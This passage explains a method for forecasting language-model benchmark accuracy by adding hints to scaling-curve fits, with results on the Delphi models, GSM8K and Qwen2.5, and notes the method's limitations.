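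C is the logarithm of the training compute, H is the amount of help, F is the floor for models that can't do the task, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Compute and help are terms in the same sum, so a small model with a large hint serves as a proxy for a larger model without one. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

The main trial used Delphi, a set of open models built for scaling studies. Their loss is very predictable. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers registered a forecast of its final loss before training it. The forecast was accurate to within 0.2% and required 300 times less compute than training the model did.

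Accuracy on GSM8K was harder to predict. Without hints, every Delphi model trained with less than 10²² operations solved at most 2% of the problems, while the largest, at 10²³, solved 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ operations gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points. The same kind of curve fitted to only the three smallest models gave a forecast that was too high. The hinted formula, which uses help from the stronger model, was within 3 points when fitted only to models of up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the target's compute.

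Across Delphi and several families of released models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The forecasts with and without hints differed most where the ordinary curve had almost no useful data. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, that curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score nearly 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model actually scored 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

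This is the best evidence so far that a late rise can be forecast while scores are still near zero. However, using a single seed for each compute budget raised the average error on Delphi from 3.3 to 10.2 points, so chance affects forecasts too. Only Delphi was designed as a ladder with one data recipe, and the formula uses total compute, so it can't separate the effect of tokens from that of parameters. Van Adrichem and colleagues' method also needs a verified worked solution to every problem in the benchmark.
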